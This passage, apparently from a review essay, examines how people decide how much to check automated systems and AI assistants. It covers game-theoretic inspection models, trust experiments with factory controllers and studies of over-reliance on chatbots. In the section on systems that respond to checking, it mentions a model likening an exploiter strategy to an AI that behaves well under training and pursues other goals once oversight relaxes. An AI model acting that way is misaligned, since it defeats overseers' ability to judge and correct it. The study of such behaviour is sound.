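A better checker should sometimes spend less time on each answer. If *a* is below about 0.42, even the first seconds of a check find too little to be worthwhile, so the analyst should not check at all. Above that level, the best time per answer rises until *a* is about 1.1, then falls because a shorter look finds enough. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) reports the same pattern for an auditor who inspects whether AI developers have removed data from their models as required. The best level of inspection is zero while violations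 are hard to detect, rises as detection gets easier, and then falls.

In the main model by Huang and colleagues, the amount of verification can vary smoothly, but a worker either does the whole task by hand or delegates all of it to the AI system. A tiny difference in skill at finding errors can therefore move a worker from one to the other. The researchers get partial delegation by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated. Partial checking can also be best when each check takes longer than the last. If the analyst's checks took one minute at the start of the week and lengthened steadily to five as she tired, checking all 200 answers would still take her ten hours. But she should now stop after 70, because each later check takes longer than the 2.4 minutes it saves.

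The worker and the employer may also lose different amounts of time to a missed error. If colleagues did half the repairs, the analyst would spend 30 minutes on each missed error and her break-even error rate would be 10%, while the firm's stayed at 5%. At an error rate of 8%, she would have good reason to check nothing, but the firm would lose time overall. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI system can make this worse, because workers who are poor at finding errors are tempted to delegate tasks they used to do well. A worker who seems complacent to her employer may therefore be responding sensibly to her own incentives. If so, warnings about overtrust will do little, and changing those incentives might do more.

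To show how their model could use real data, they apply it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases, and the AI system did so in 14. With the system, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time per case than when working alone. On the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9% of the system's errors. That figure depends on a difference of one case and on the assumption that the clinician handed every case to the system. It illustrates the method but is hardly evidence about clinicians.

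### When the source responds to checking

All these models assume that checking does not change how often the source makes errors. Game theorists use the inspection game for situations where it does. Suppose the analyst buys answers from a freelance researcher, who can look each one up or guess. Guessing saves him ten minutes, but he loses 50 if she catches it. For simplicity, all his guesses are wrong and everything he looks up is right.

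If she checked every answer, he would never guess. Her checks would then find nothing, so she would stop, and he would start guessing, which would give her a reason to check again. Whatever fixed choice each of them makes, one would gain by switching. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the game's general form, the only equilibrium has both sides randomising.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, explain how to find the two rates, each of which must leave the other side indifferent. A guess gains the researcher ten minutes but loses him 50 if she checks, so he is indifferent when she checks 10/50, or 20%, of his answers. A check takes her three minutes and saves her 60 if he guessed, so she is indifferent when he guesses 3/60, or 5%, of the time. His guessing rate equals her break-even error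 rate, the only rate at which partial checking loses her no more time than checking everything or nothing.

Each person's rate depends on how much time the other stands to spend or lose, which leads to a well-known paradox. Doubling the researcher's penalty to 100 minutes would halve the analyst's checking to 10%, but the researcher would still guess 5% of the time. To reduce his guessing in equilibrium, the analyst needs quicker checks. If a check took one minute, the researcher would guess on only 1.7% of questions.

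People do not settle back into this equilibrium after a disturbance. Ishikawa and Fontanari model large populations of citizens, who may break a rule, and inspectors, who may look for violations. Everyone tends to copy whoever does better. When violations are rare, inspectors do better by not inspecting, so they stop. Violations then spread until inspecting is the better choice again, and they fall once inspectors resume. The rates of violation and inspection circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it or further away, and their averages over a full cycle exactly equal the equilibrium values. A period with few checks and few violations may therefore be one phase of a cycle rather than a sign that checks have become unnecessary.

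In smaller populations, chance eventually ends the cycle at an extreme. In simulations of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, violations usually died out if the penalty was very high or barely above the gain, and were more likely to take over at penalties in between. The researchers expect that if inspectors are much scarcer and violations start out too rare for inspection to be worthwhile, inspection will disappear first and violations will then take over. These outcomes depend partly on the assumption that people only copy one another, so a strategy nobody uses can never return.

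An inspector who can commit to a checking rate does much better. In equilibrium, the analyst loses an average of three minutes per answer, whether she checks it or not. If she could bind herself to checking slightly more than 20% of answers, the researcher would never gain by guessing, and the analyst's average loss would fall to about 0.6 minutes. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a similar result for an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over time. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The commitment must be binding, because once the researcher has stopped guessing, the analyst's checks find nothing and she would save time by skipping them.

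### Strategies that check less over time

People who deal repeatedly with the same partner can also decide how much to check based on the partner's record. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) modelled this in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Both score 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other loses 1. A player gives up 0.25 points to find out what the partner did.

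The model includes three familiar strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which checks every round and copies the partner's last move. Han and colleagues added two more. An occasional checker plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, then cooperates and checks each round with probability *p*, normally 0.25. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. An exploiter cooperates until it reaches the same threshold and then always defects.

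The paper's formulas give the following total scores over 50 rounds, for players that check at different rates after the threshold.

| Checks after the threshold | Score with a partner that always cooperates | Score with an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Every round (tit-for-tat) | 37.5 | −10.5 |
| One round in four | 46.3 | −12.5 |
| One round in 25 | 48.8 | −25.5 |
| Never | 49.3 | −44.8 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, which checks every round, checking one round in four gains 8.8 points with a cooperative partner and loses two with an exploiter, who is caught after about four rounds. If these were the only two kinds of partner, checking one round in four would beat tit-for-tat as long as fewer than about four fifths of partners were exploiters. Checking one round in 25 gains little more with a cooperative partner and lets an exploiter take advantage for about 21 rounds, so it would beat tit-for-tat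 only if fewer than about 43% of partners were exploiters.

Han and colleagues then let the five strategies compete in a population of 100 players, who tended to copy more successful players. Occasional checking was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. If checks cost much more, constant defection took over. The success of occasional checking also depended on the stakes, which the researchers varied while keeping the cost of a check fixed. In short relationships with very high stakes, exploiters dominated because too few rounds of mutual cooperation were left to make up for what occasional checkers lost to exploiters. In longer relationships, occasional checkers succeeded over a wider range of stakes. An intermediate checking rate worked best whenever checks cost anything.

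In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), Perret, Han and colleagues extended the model to the Snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply to a partner who defects, and the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to a partner who cooperates but is risky if the partner may not. They also let players make mistakes. Occasional checking remained common in all three games. When players made no mistakes, it increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high, and had little effect in the Stag Hunt. With a moderate rate of mistakes, it increased cooperation in all three games.

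Mistakes give occasional checkers an advantage because a mistake they don't check has no consequences, whereas a single mistake between two tit-for-tat players leads to retaliation and can end their cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, occasional checking increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. Occasional checkers became less common as mistakes increased, but still made up a considerable share at a 5% mistake rate.

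Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, so their results describe what players do, not what they expect of each other. They mention an experiment in which people had to pay to learn what a partner had done with their money. Participants checked less when checking cost them money, and less in later rounds, as an occasional checker would. The model has considerable limits, since its threshold and checking rate are fixed, and a player who has caught one defection never goes back to checking less often.

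### Systems that err and systems that respond

The break-even rule, the value of information and the models of thoroughness all apply to a system that merely makes errors. If the analyst doubles her checks of such a system, she catches twice as many errors but doesn't deter any, so nothing makes her checking rate cycle. She should still choose which answers to check at random, so that they are representative of the ones she doesn't check.

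The inspection game and the exploiter require a source whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is checking. A good record under observation may reveal nothing about how such a source behaves when unchecked. When the occasional checker reaches its threshold, a cooperator and an exploiter have the same record. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes. Their model assumes this behaviour in one kind of player, so the results show what would follow if such systems existed but give no evidence about how common they are.

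Using a strategy designed for exploiters on a system that merely errs can waste a lot of the analyst's time, because a routine error sends her back to constant checking, as it did under the similar strategy in Bashir and colleagues' model. The occasional checker would then check every answer permanently, which at a 4% error rate takes her two hours a week more than checking none.

Even if an AI system doesn't respond to checks, its developer might. A company has more reason to fix errors when its customers notice them, so a developer and all of its users could be in something like the inspection game, played over months rather than from one answer to the next. One analyst's checks would barely influence the developer, so she would still do best to treat the error rate as given, even if all the users together would gain from checking more.

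## Controlled experiments with automated systems

Researchers can test some of these models' assumptions in the laboratory, where they set a system's reliability, introduce faults at chosen moments and record what people do. Most of the experiments described here used factory controllers, alarms or forecasting formulas. People's trust in these systems usually changed gradually, but they often switched completely between using a system and not using it.

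### The juice-plant experiments

Many of the early findings come from a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Operators have to produce as much juice as they can without burning it or having to recycle it, and they can run two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study, as Yang and colleagues describe it, each operator completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked well and fell sharply after trials 26 and 40, when the researchers made it respond inaccurately.

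The effects of a fault lasted over several trials, according to Lee (1992) in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis on four experiments with the plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reports that trust could start to recover while a fault continued but did not return to its earlier level. Perhaps operators learned what the faulty pump did and how to compensate for it. Their trust was only partly stable over those three days. Jieun Lee also cites driving studies in which trust recovered fully. In one, an automated car's occasional requests for the driver to take over lowered trust only briefly.

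In the second experiment of Lee's thesis, a statistical model based on operators' trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers. These figures probably overstate how well trust predicts use, because the model also includes each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control and, as Gao and Lee note, their previous use. Previous use is a good predictor for operators who rarely change mode.

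*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators gave up automatic control more readily than manual control. They switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control. The others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. The trap for a distrusted system would produce this behavior, but so would a preference for being in control.

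Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that distrust of one function of a plant component lowered trust in another function of the same component, but not in independent components or in other systems. People therefore seem able to limit the scope of their trust when its boundaries follow the visible parts of a machine. A chatbot has no such parts, so an analyst who catches her assistant inventing a court ruling may find it harder to keep trusting what it tells her about company registers. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

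Later experiments have not reproduced all of their results. FORRT's atlas of replication studies records one attempt to replicate the paper, which it lists as failed. The main disagreement is over what predicts trust. In the original experiments, faith in the machine predicted trust at first, then its dependability did, and finally its predictability. When Jieun Lee repeated the work with a reprogrammed milk plant and 12 students, and later with engineering students, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Her experiments confirmed that trust can recover after a fault if the machine then works without error, though the faults had fairly small effects on trust.

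### Complete switches and gradual trust

Gao and Lee fitted their threshold model to data from a later juice-plant experiment, in which 24 people each completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. There were no faults on the first day or in the first six trials of the second and third days. In the last ten trials of the second day, either automatic or manual control developed faults that grew from trial to trial, and on the third day the other kind of control did. Operators usually spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode.

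This all-or-nothing use is compatible with gradual changes in trust, because operators in Gao and Lee's model switch only when the gap between trust and self-confidence crosses a threshold. In the experiment, trust did fall and recover gradually, over several trials. When people switch a machine on and off is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

The experiment also gave operators little reason to divide a trial between modes. A controller's capability stayed constant during each four-minute trial, so the mode that was better at the start remained better, much as in Deming's all-or-none rule for inspection. The data therefore cannot show whether people would divide a trial when that was best. An operator who chose automatic mode in 30 of 38 trials still relied on it partially over the three days, even if she used a single mode within each trial.

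Monitoring can vary more by degree, since an operator in automatic mode can watch the plant closely or hardly at all. In the fourth experiment of Lee's thesis, operators monitored automation more often if they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship. Both results support the view that trust reduces checking. The chatbot studies by Pyae and by Yazan and colleagues gave mixed evidence on this.

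In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) detected no effect of pilots' stated trust on their use of automation. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials of a computer exercise with four simultaneous tasks, any of which they could hand to automation. The researchers also detected no effect from whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable, but use did vary with the kind of task. Of 68 opportunities for each task, pilots chose to automate resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

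The pilots' choices look like scope-limited reliance, but those choices depended on the demands of the work, not on differences in reliability. With only 17 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to tell a 70% reliable system from a 90% reliable one. The juice-plant operators, by contrast, had days of practice and met faults that were hard to miss.

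### How trust moves after each outcome

Other experiments have asked people to rate their trust after every outcome. In one by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each trial, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. Their trust, rated from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation, depending on the circumstances, and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one right 80% of the time and 82 for one right 90% of the time.

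Trust would not be stable if it changed in steps of constant size. If every success added 1.6 points and every failure subtracted 4.3, roughly the averages of those figures, trust would hold steady only for an aid that was right about 73% of the time. It would rise to the top of the scale with a better aid and fall to the bottom with a worse one. For trust to settle between those extremes, the size of the steps has to change with experience or with the current level of trust. Guo and Yang built shrinking steps into their model, and most of their 39 participants reported trust that varied at the start of 100 trials and then settled.

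People lost less trust in the aid when its errors did no harm. When participants in the picture experiment had the right answer and the aid recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Both errors were equally good evidence about the aid's accuracy. If users of AI assistants react in the same way, an error that the analyst catches in time will lower her trust less than one that reaches a client, and she may end up trusting the assistant too much because her checks catch its errors.

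### Three patterns of trust

Guo and Yang identified three types of people: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust follows the researchers' model and settles; oscillators, whose trust swings widely; and disbelievers, who report little trust throughout. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone.

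Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found them again in a larger sample of 130. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen. Every ten seconds, a detector reported whether a new set of drone photographs showed a person, and participants could switch screens to check the photographs themselves. The detector was right in 62% to 70% of trials, a lower range than in the earlier experiments.

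| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Trials in which they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Trials in which they followed the detector unchecked | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Tracking score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |

The disbelievers' extra checks made their tracking worse, and their detection scores were not significantly better than anyone else's. The oscillators did about as well overall as the Bayesian decision makers and checked about as often, so unstable trust need not mean unusual behaviour. Settled trust need not mean moderate checking either. Among the Bayesian decision makers, the checking rate had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, more than if every rate from 0% to 100% had been equally common, so many of them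 probably checked either most of the time or seldom.

The disbelievers seem to have distrusted the detector from the start. Chung and Yang's average fitted parameters for this group imply a starting trust of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and give a failure 15 times the weight of a success. For the Bayesian decision makers, the starting value was about 0.64 and the two weights were nearly equal. Their trust stayed near that value, but this is weak evidence that people learn how reliable a system is, because 0.64 was already close to the detector's real reliability.

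A single trust rating also doesn't separate trust in a system's alarms from trust in its all-clears. The 62% reliable detector was right in only eight of its 44 alarms but in 54 of its 56 all-clears. A sensible participant would have accepted nearly every all-clear and checked the alarms. Asked for one number, she could only have reported something in the middle, and the researchers would have learned little from it about how she was using the detector.

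The division into three types is partly a product of the method. The researchers grouped people by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted it, using a clustering algorithm, which will find groups in almost any data. It is also hard to predict a person's type. In both follow-up experiments, disbelievers tended to have lower expectations of automation beforehand. But when Chung and Yang predicted people's types from seven personal characteristics, they were right 70% of the time, about as often as if they had called everyone a Bayesian decision maker.

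### Missed failures and complacency

People who know that an automated system sometimes fails may still not notice when it does. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave participants two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures.

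The usual interpretation is that people can turn their attention to other work when a system's reliability is steady, but have a reason to keep checking when it changes. Whether this counts as complacency depends on how often they should have checked. Moray and Inagaki (2000) pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* that an operator who divides her attention perfectly will still miss some failures, because she cannot look everywhere at once. To show that people check too little, researchers therefore need to compare their checking with the best possible schedule, not just report a low detection rate.

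Missed failures do not simply reflect high stated trust. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. People who use an AI assistant to save time probably have other work competing for their attention.

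Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 participants run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked up. Some participants had encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only been warned that these could occur. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked more, although a warning can convey the same information. Even they did not check enough to verify every diagnosis fully. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least.

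### Leaving an algorithm after seeing it err

Seeing a system make errors can also lead people to reject it even when it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. In the first study, roughly two thirds of those who had not seen the model forecast chose it, compared with roughly a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, and people who had seen it outperform a human forecaster were still less likely to choose it.

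Some of this loss of confidence could be reasonable, since a person who expected a nearly perfect model should think less of it after seeing it make sizeable errors. But that does not justify preferring a forecaster who makes larger errors. The participants resemble an analyst who accepts that her assistant makes mistakes but stops using it after the first one she sees, except that they also had evidence that the alternative was worse.

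Participants were much more willing to rely on a model when they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that just under half of participants chose a model whose forecasts they could not change, compared with about three quarters of those who could make limited changes. In another study, people who could move a forecast by only two percentile points were about as likely to use the model as those who could move it by ten. Many people who seem to reject an algorithm may therefore be objecting to relying on it completely.

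In the 2015 experiments, participants chose once between the model and a person for all the remaining forecasts. The results show that people leave a system after seeing it err, but not whether they stay away, because participants could not try the model again later. The juice-plant operators could try their pumps again.

### Choosing between opinions and averaging them

People often choose between advice and their own opinion even when they could combine the two. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) had people estimate quantities, see someone else's estimates and then revise their own. In individual revisions, people kept their own number or adopted the other person's more often than they averaged the two. A mix of such choices can look like graded trust when it is averaged. Studies of this kind typically find that people move about 30% of the way towards the advice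 on average. If six people in ten ignore a piece of advice, two average it with their own view and two adopt it outright, the mean weight is 30% although nobody gave it that weight.

They would often have done better by averaging, because two people's errors frequently fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 72 and the estimates are 60 and 80, the average misses by two and the better estimate by eight. Choosing is better when one source is much more accurate than the other and the person can tell which. Both conditions may well hold when an AI assistant is far better than its user at a task, but the advice in these experiments came from other people, so they cannot show how often users of AI would choose or average. Many of an assistant's answers, such as the name of a court, cannot be averaged. A user who half believes such an answer can look it up, use it or leave it out.

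### Short sessions and quick feedback

None of these experiments lasted long enough to reveal a slow drift. The juice-plant operators worked for three days, the drone searches took about 52 minutes and Chung and Yang's 100 trials took about half an hour. In that time people have little chance to form habits, and they don't go through a busy week that might interrupt their checking. The tasks were also simpler than much of what people ask of AI. A photograph either shows a person or does not, so participants could check the detector in a few seconds and usually be sure of the result.

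The quick feedback matters even more. After every trial, Chung and Yang told participants whether the detector had been right, even if they had not looked at the photographs. This prevented the loop in which people who trust a system too much check it less and therefore learn of fewer errors. Each participant also learned of 30 to 38 errors in half an hour. The analyst, checking one time in ten, would need 38 to 48 weeks to find as many.

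## Controlled experiments with language models

Users of a language model get a complete, fluent answer whether or not it is right, and they often have nothing like the drone photographs to check it against. In recent experiments, people accepted many wrong answers. They may have relied heavily on the model from the first question, checked its answers at first and then checked less, or checked but missed the errors. Researchers often treat these explanations as one, although each calls for a different remedy.

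An experiment that records only people's final answers cannot show whether they verified the AI's advice or were sceptical of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of people using AI advice. All 18 examine whether people relied on the advice, but only six examine whether they verified it, and two whether they were sceptical of it. The paper also distinguishes attempting to verify an answer from succeeding.

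### Answering instead of declining

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline any question. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent a wrong answer. This ruled out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for heavy use of its advice.

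In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. About a tenth of the requests to the AI failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 other people, using wrong answers that the model had given earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those who could ask it declined 3%.

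The three later experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
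| 843 people, AI on request, payment rule repeated at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have dropped answers that would have been correct. They were also much more confident in the 812-person experiment, the only one that measured confidence. When there was no payment, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

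Payment restored only a little caution. In the 812-person experiment, it had no clear effect on how often people declined. When the researchers repeated the payment rule at each question, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI also declined more, so the gap between the groups stayed about the same. Payment had a clearer effect on how often people used the AI. In the 843-person experiment, paid participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Across the three experiments, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points. The stake was only ten cents, and a larger one might have more effect.

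The paid participants with AI were right to answer, given how confident they were. When a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above one half, and their average confidence was 73.5. Their decision rule was sound, but they lost about six cents a question because their confidence was far too high. A warning to decline when unsure would have done little to help, because they did not feel unsure.

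Participants' confidence may also have been a reasonable guess from past experience. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Participants received no feedback between questions that could have shown them this assistant was different. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people relied heavily on the assistant from the start, but not that they checked less over time, because the researchers did not record whether anyone looked answers up elsewhere.

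### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Few people could have worked out the film details for themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead used seven puzzles that people can solve with some thought but that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

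In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, whether or not they consulted it. Their confidence averaged 77%, versus 65% for people working alone, and did not clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

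Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, they count surrender in 73.2% of the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the final answer. Someone who thought hard about the bat and the ball, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would also be counted. This could be common, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, and it suggests a smaller effect than the 73.2% does.

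In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether it was right. Averages across all participants therefore describe neither the people who ignored the chatbot nor those who used it regularly. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow what it told them.

The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they were more selective and not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same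 people received both the money and the feedback, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

### Checks that miss the error

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants saw a chatbot's answer with each question and could check it by clicking a button below that opened a web search. Much of the checking seems to have done little good. Participants were no more likely to visit websites outside AI tools when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and visiting such websites did not predict a correct final answer.

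Carelessness is only one possible explanation. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot said that Venezuela has the most plant diversity in South America after Brazil. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, but a Wikipedia list put Venezuela ahead, so a participant who checked might have found a source that seemed to confirm the error. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and treated a single agreeing source as enough. The browser log recorded which pages they opened but not what they read there, so it can't show whether they overlooked a correction or never came across one.

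People who consulted other AI tools more often got more answers right, and the researchers suggest using such tools to verify answers. But individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more than they usually did. People who seek a second AI opinion may simply be better at such questions.

Participants' accounts also differed from the log. In their written explanations, 115 of the 199 said they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 of those 115 had visited non-AI websites for some questions and not for others. Some of the other 61 may have checked selectively with AI tools. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys in which most people say they verify selectively.

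In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a language model's replies while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They logged clicks, scrolling and copying, and counted how many errors remained in the finished work. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a wrong reply and asked the model follow-up questions, but then accepted the error anyway. They had noticed that something might be wrong, so they were neither trusting the model blindly nor failing to pay attention. Their check failed because they asked the same model that had given the wrong reply. The study's time limits made the model's help necessary and may also have discouraged slower checks.

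### Change within a session

High reliance at the start of an experiment is not in itself drift. It could result from earlier drift, if participants had gradually stopped checking chatbots in the months before, or from good experience with accurate systems. Researchers who start measuring at the first question cannot distinguish these histories, but they can see whether reliance changes during the experiment.

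In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people who had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the task alone. Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per request and self-confidence fell by 0.115. In Gao and Lee's model, the gap between the two drives the use of automation. At those rates, the gap would widen by about 1.1 points over five requests, roughly the number participants made.

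Park and colleagues classed trust as stable for 76.5% of participants, rising for 15.6% and falling for 1.0%. For the rest, trust changed and then returned to its earlier level. They report that trust rose mainly among participants who started with low trust. Their method partly guarantees this, because they required a rise of at least two points, which is impossible for anyone who starts at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. The stable group's average starting trust was 5.96, so many of its members could not have been classed as rising.

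Self-confidence had more room to change, and it fell by at least two points for 27.5% of participants. These people more often asked the model to edit their text directly, and their essays contained more of its wording and ideas. Another 10.9% lost confidence but regained it. They asked for feedback on their own drafts more often than those whose confidence stayed down. It is unclear whether the kind of request affected people's confidence or the other way round.

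The essay study is evidence that attitudes can move towards reliance within half an hour, but the researchers did not measure whether people checked less. The study also cannot show whether the rise in trust was justified, because an essay has no single right answer and participants received no feedback on errors. Park and colleagues suggest that people treated each fluent reply as a success, which would make trust grow whatever the quality of the help.

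*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that controlled both an assistant's record on factual questions and what people learned about that record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for one of the options. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth discussion tested how persuasive the model had become.

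When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, models with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and models that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the model's record made no difference. Participants evidently could not tell from the arguments alone which models were unreliable. Their reliance was high in the early discussions, fell only when they had evidence of errors, and rose little after good results. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

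Partial trust requires people to distinguish degrees of reliability, not just a perfect adviser from a useless one, and the results on this are less clear. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants and gave them feedback, a model with a perfect record moved people's confidence 14 points further than one that had been right half the time. But Jones and colleagues found no clear difference between these two models in how often they persuaded people, and none between the model that was right half the time and the one that was always wrong. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed real differences. Four discussions also give people very little experience from which to learn how reliable a model is.

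None of these results settles whether people check less after a run of correct answers and resume checking after an error. The nearest evidence is the browser log kept by Yazan and colleagues. Participants were about as likely to visit non-AI websites for the last question as for the first, so checking did not fall over the session. They sent fewer messages to the chatbot as they went on, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. However, the task had only six questions, and nobody told participants which of the chatbot's answers were right. Shaw and Nave gave feedback on each puzzle, but they report averages over the session and leave the effect of repeated use to future work.

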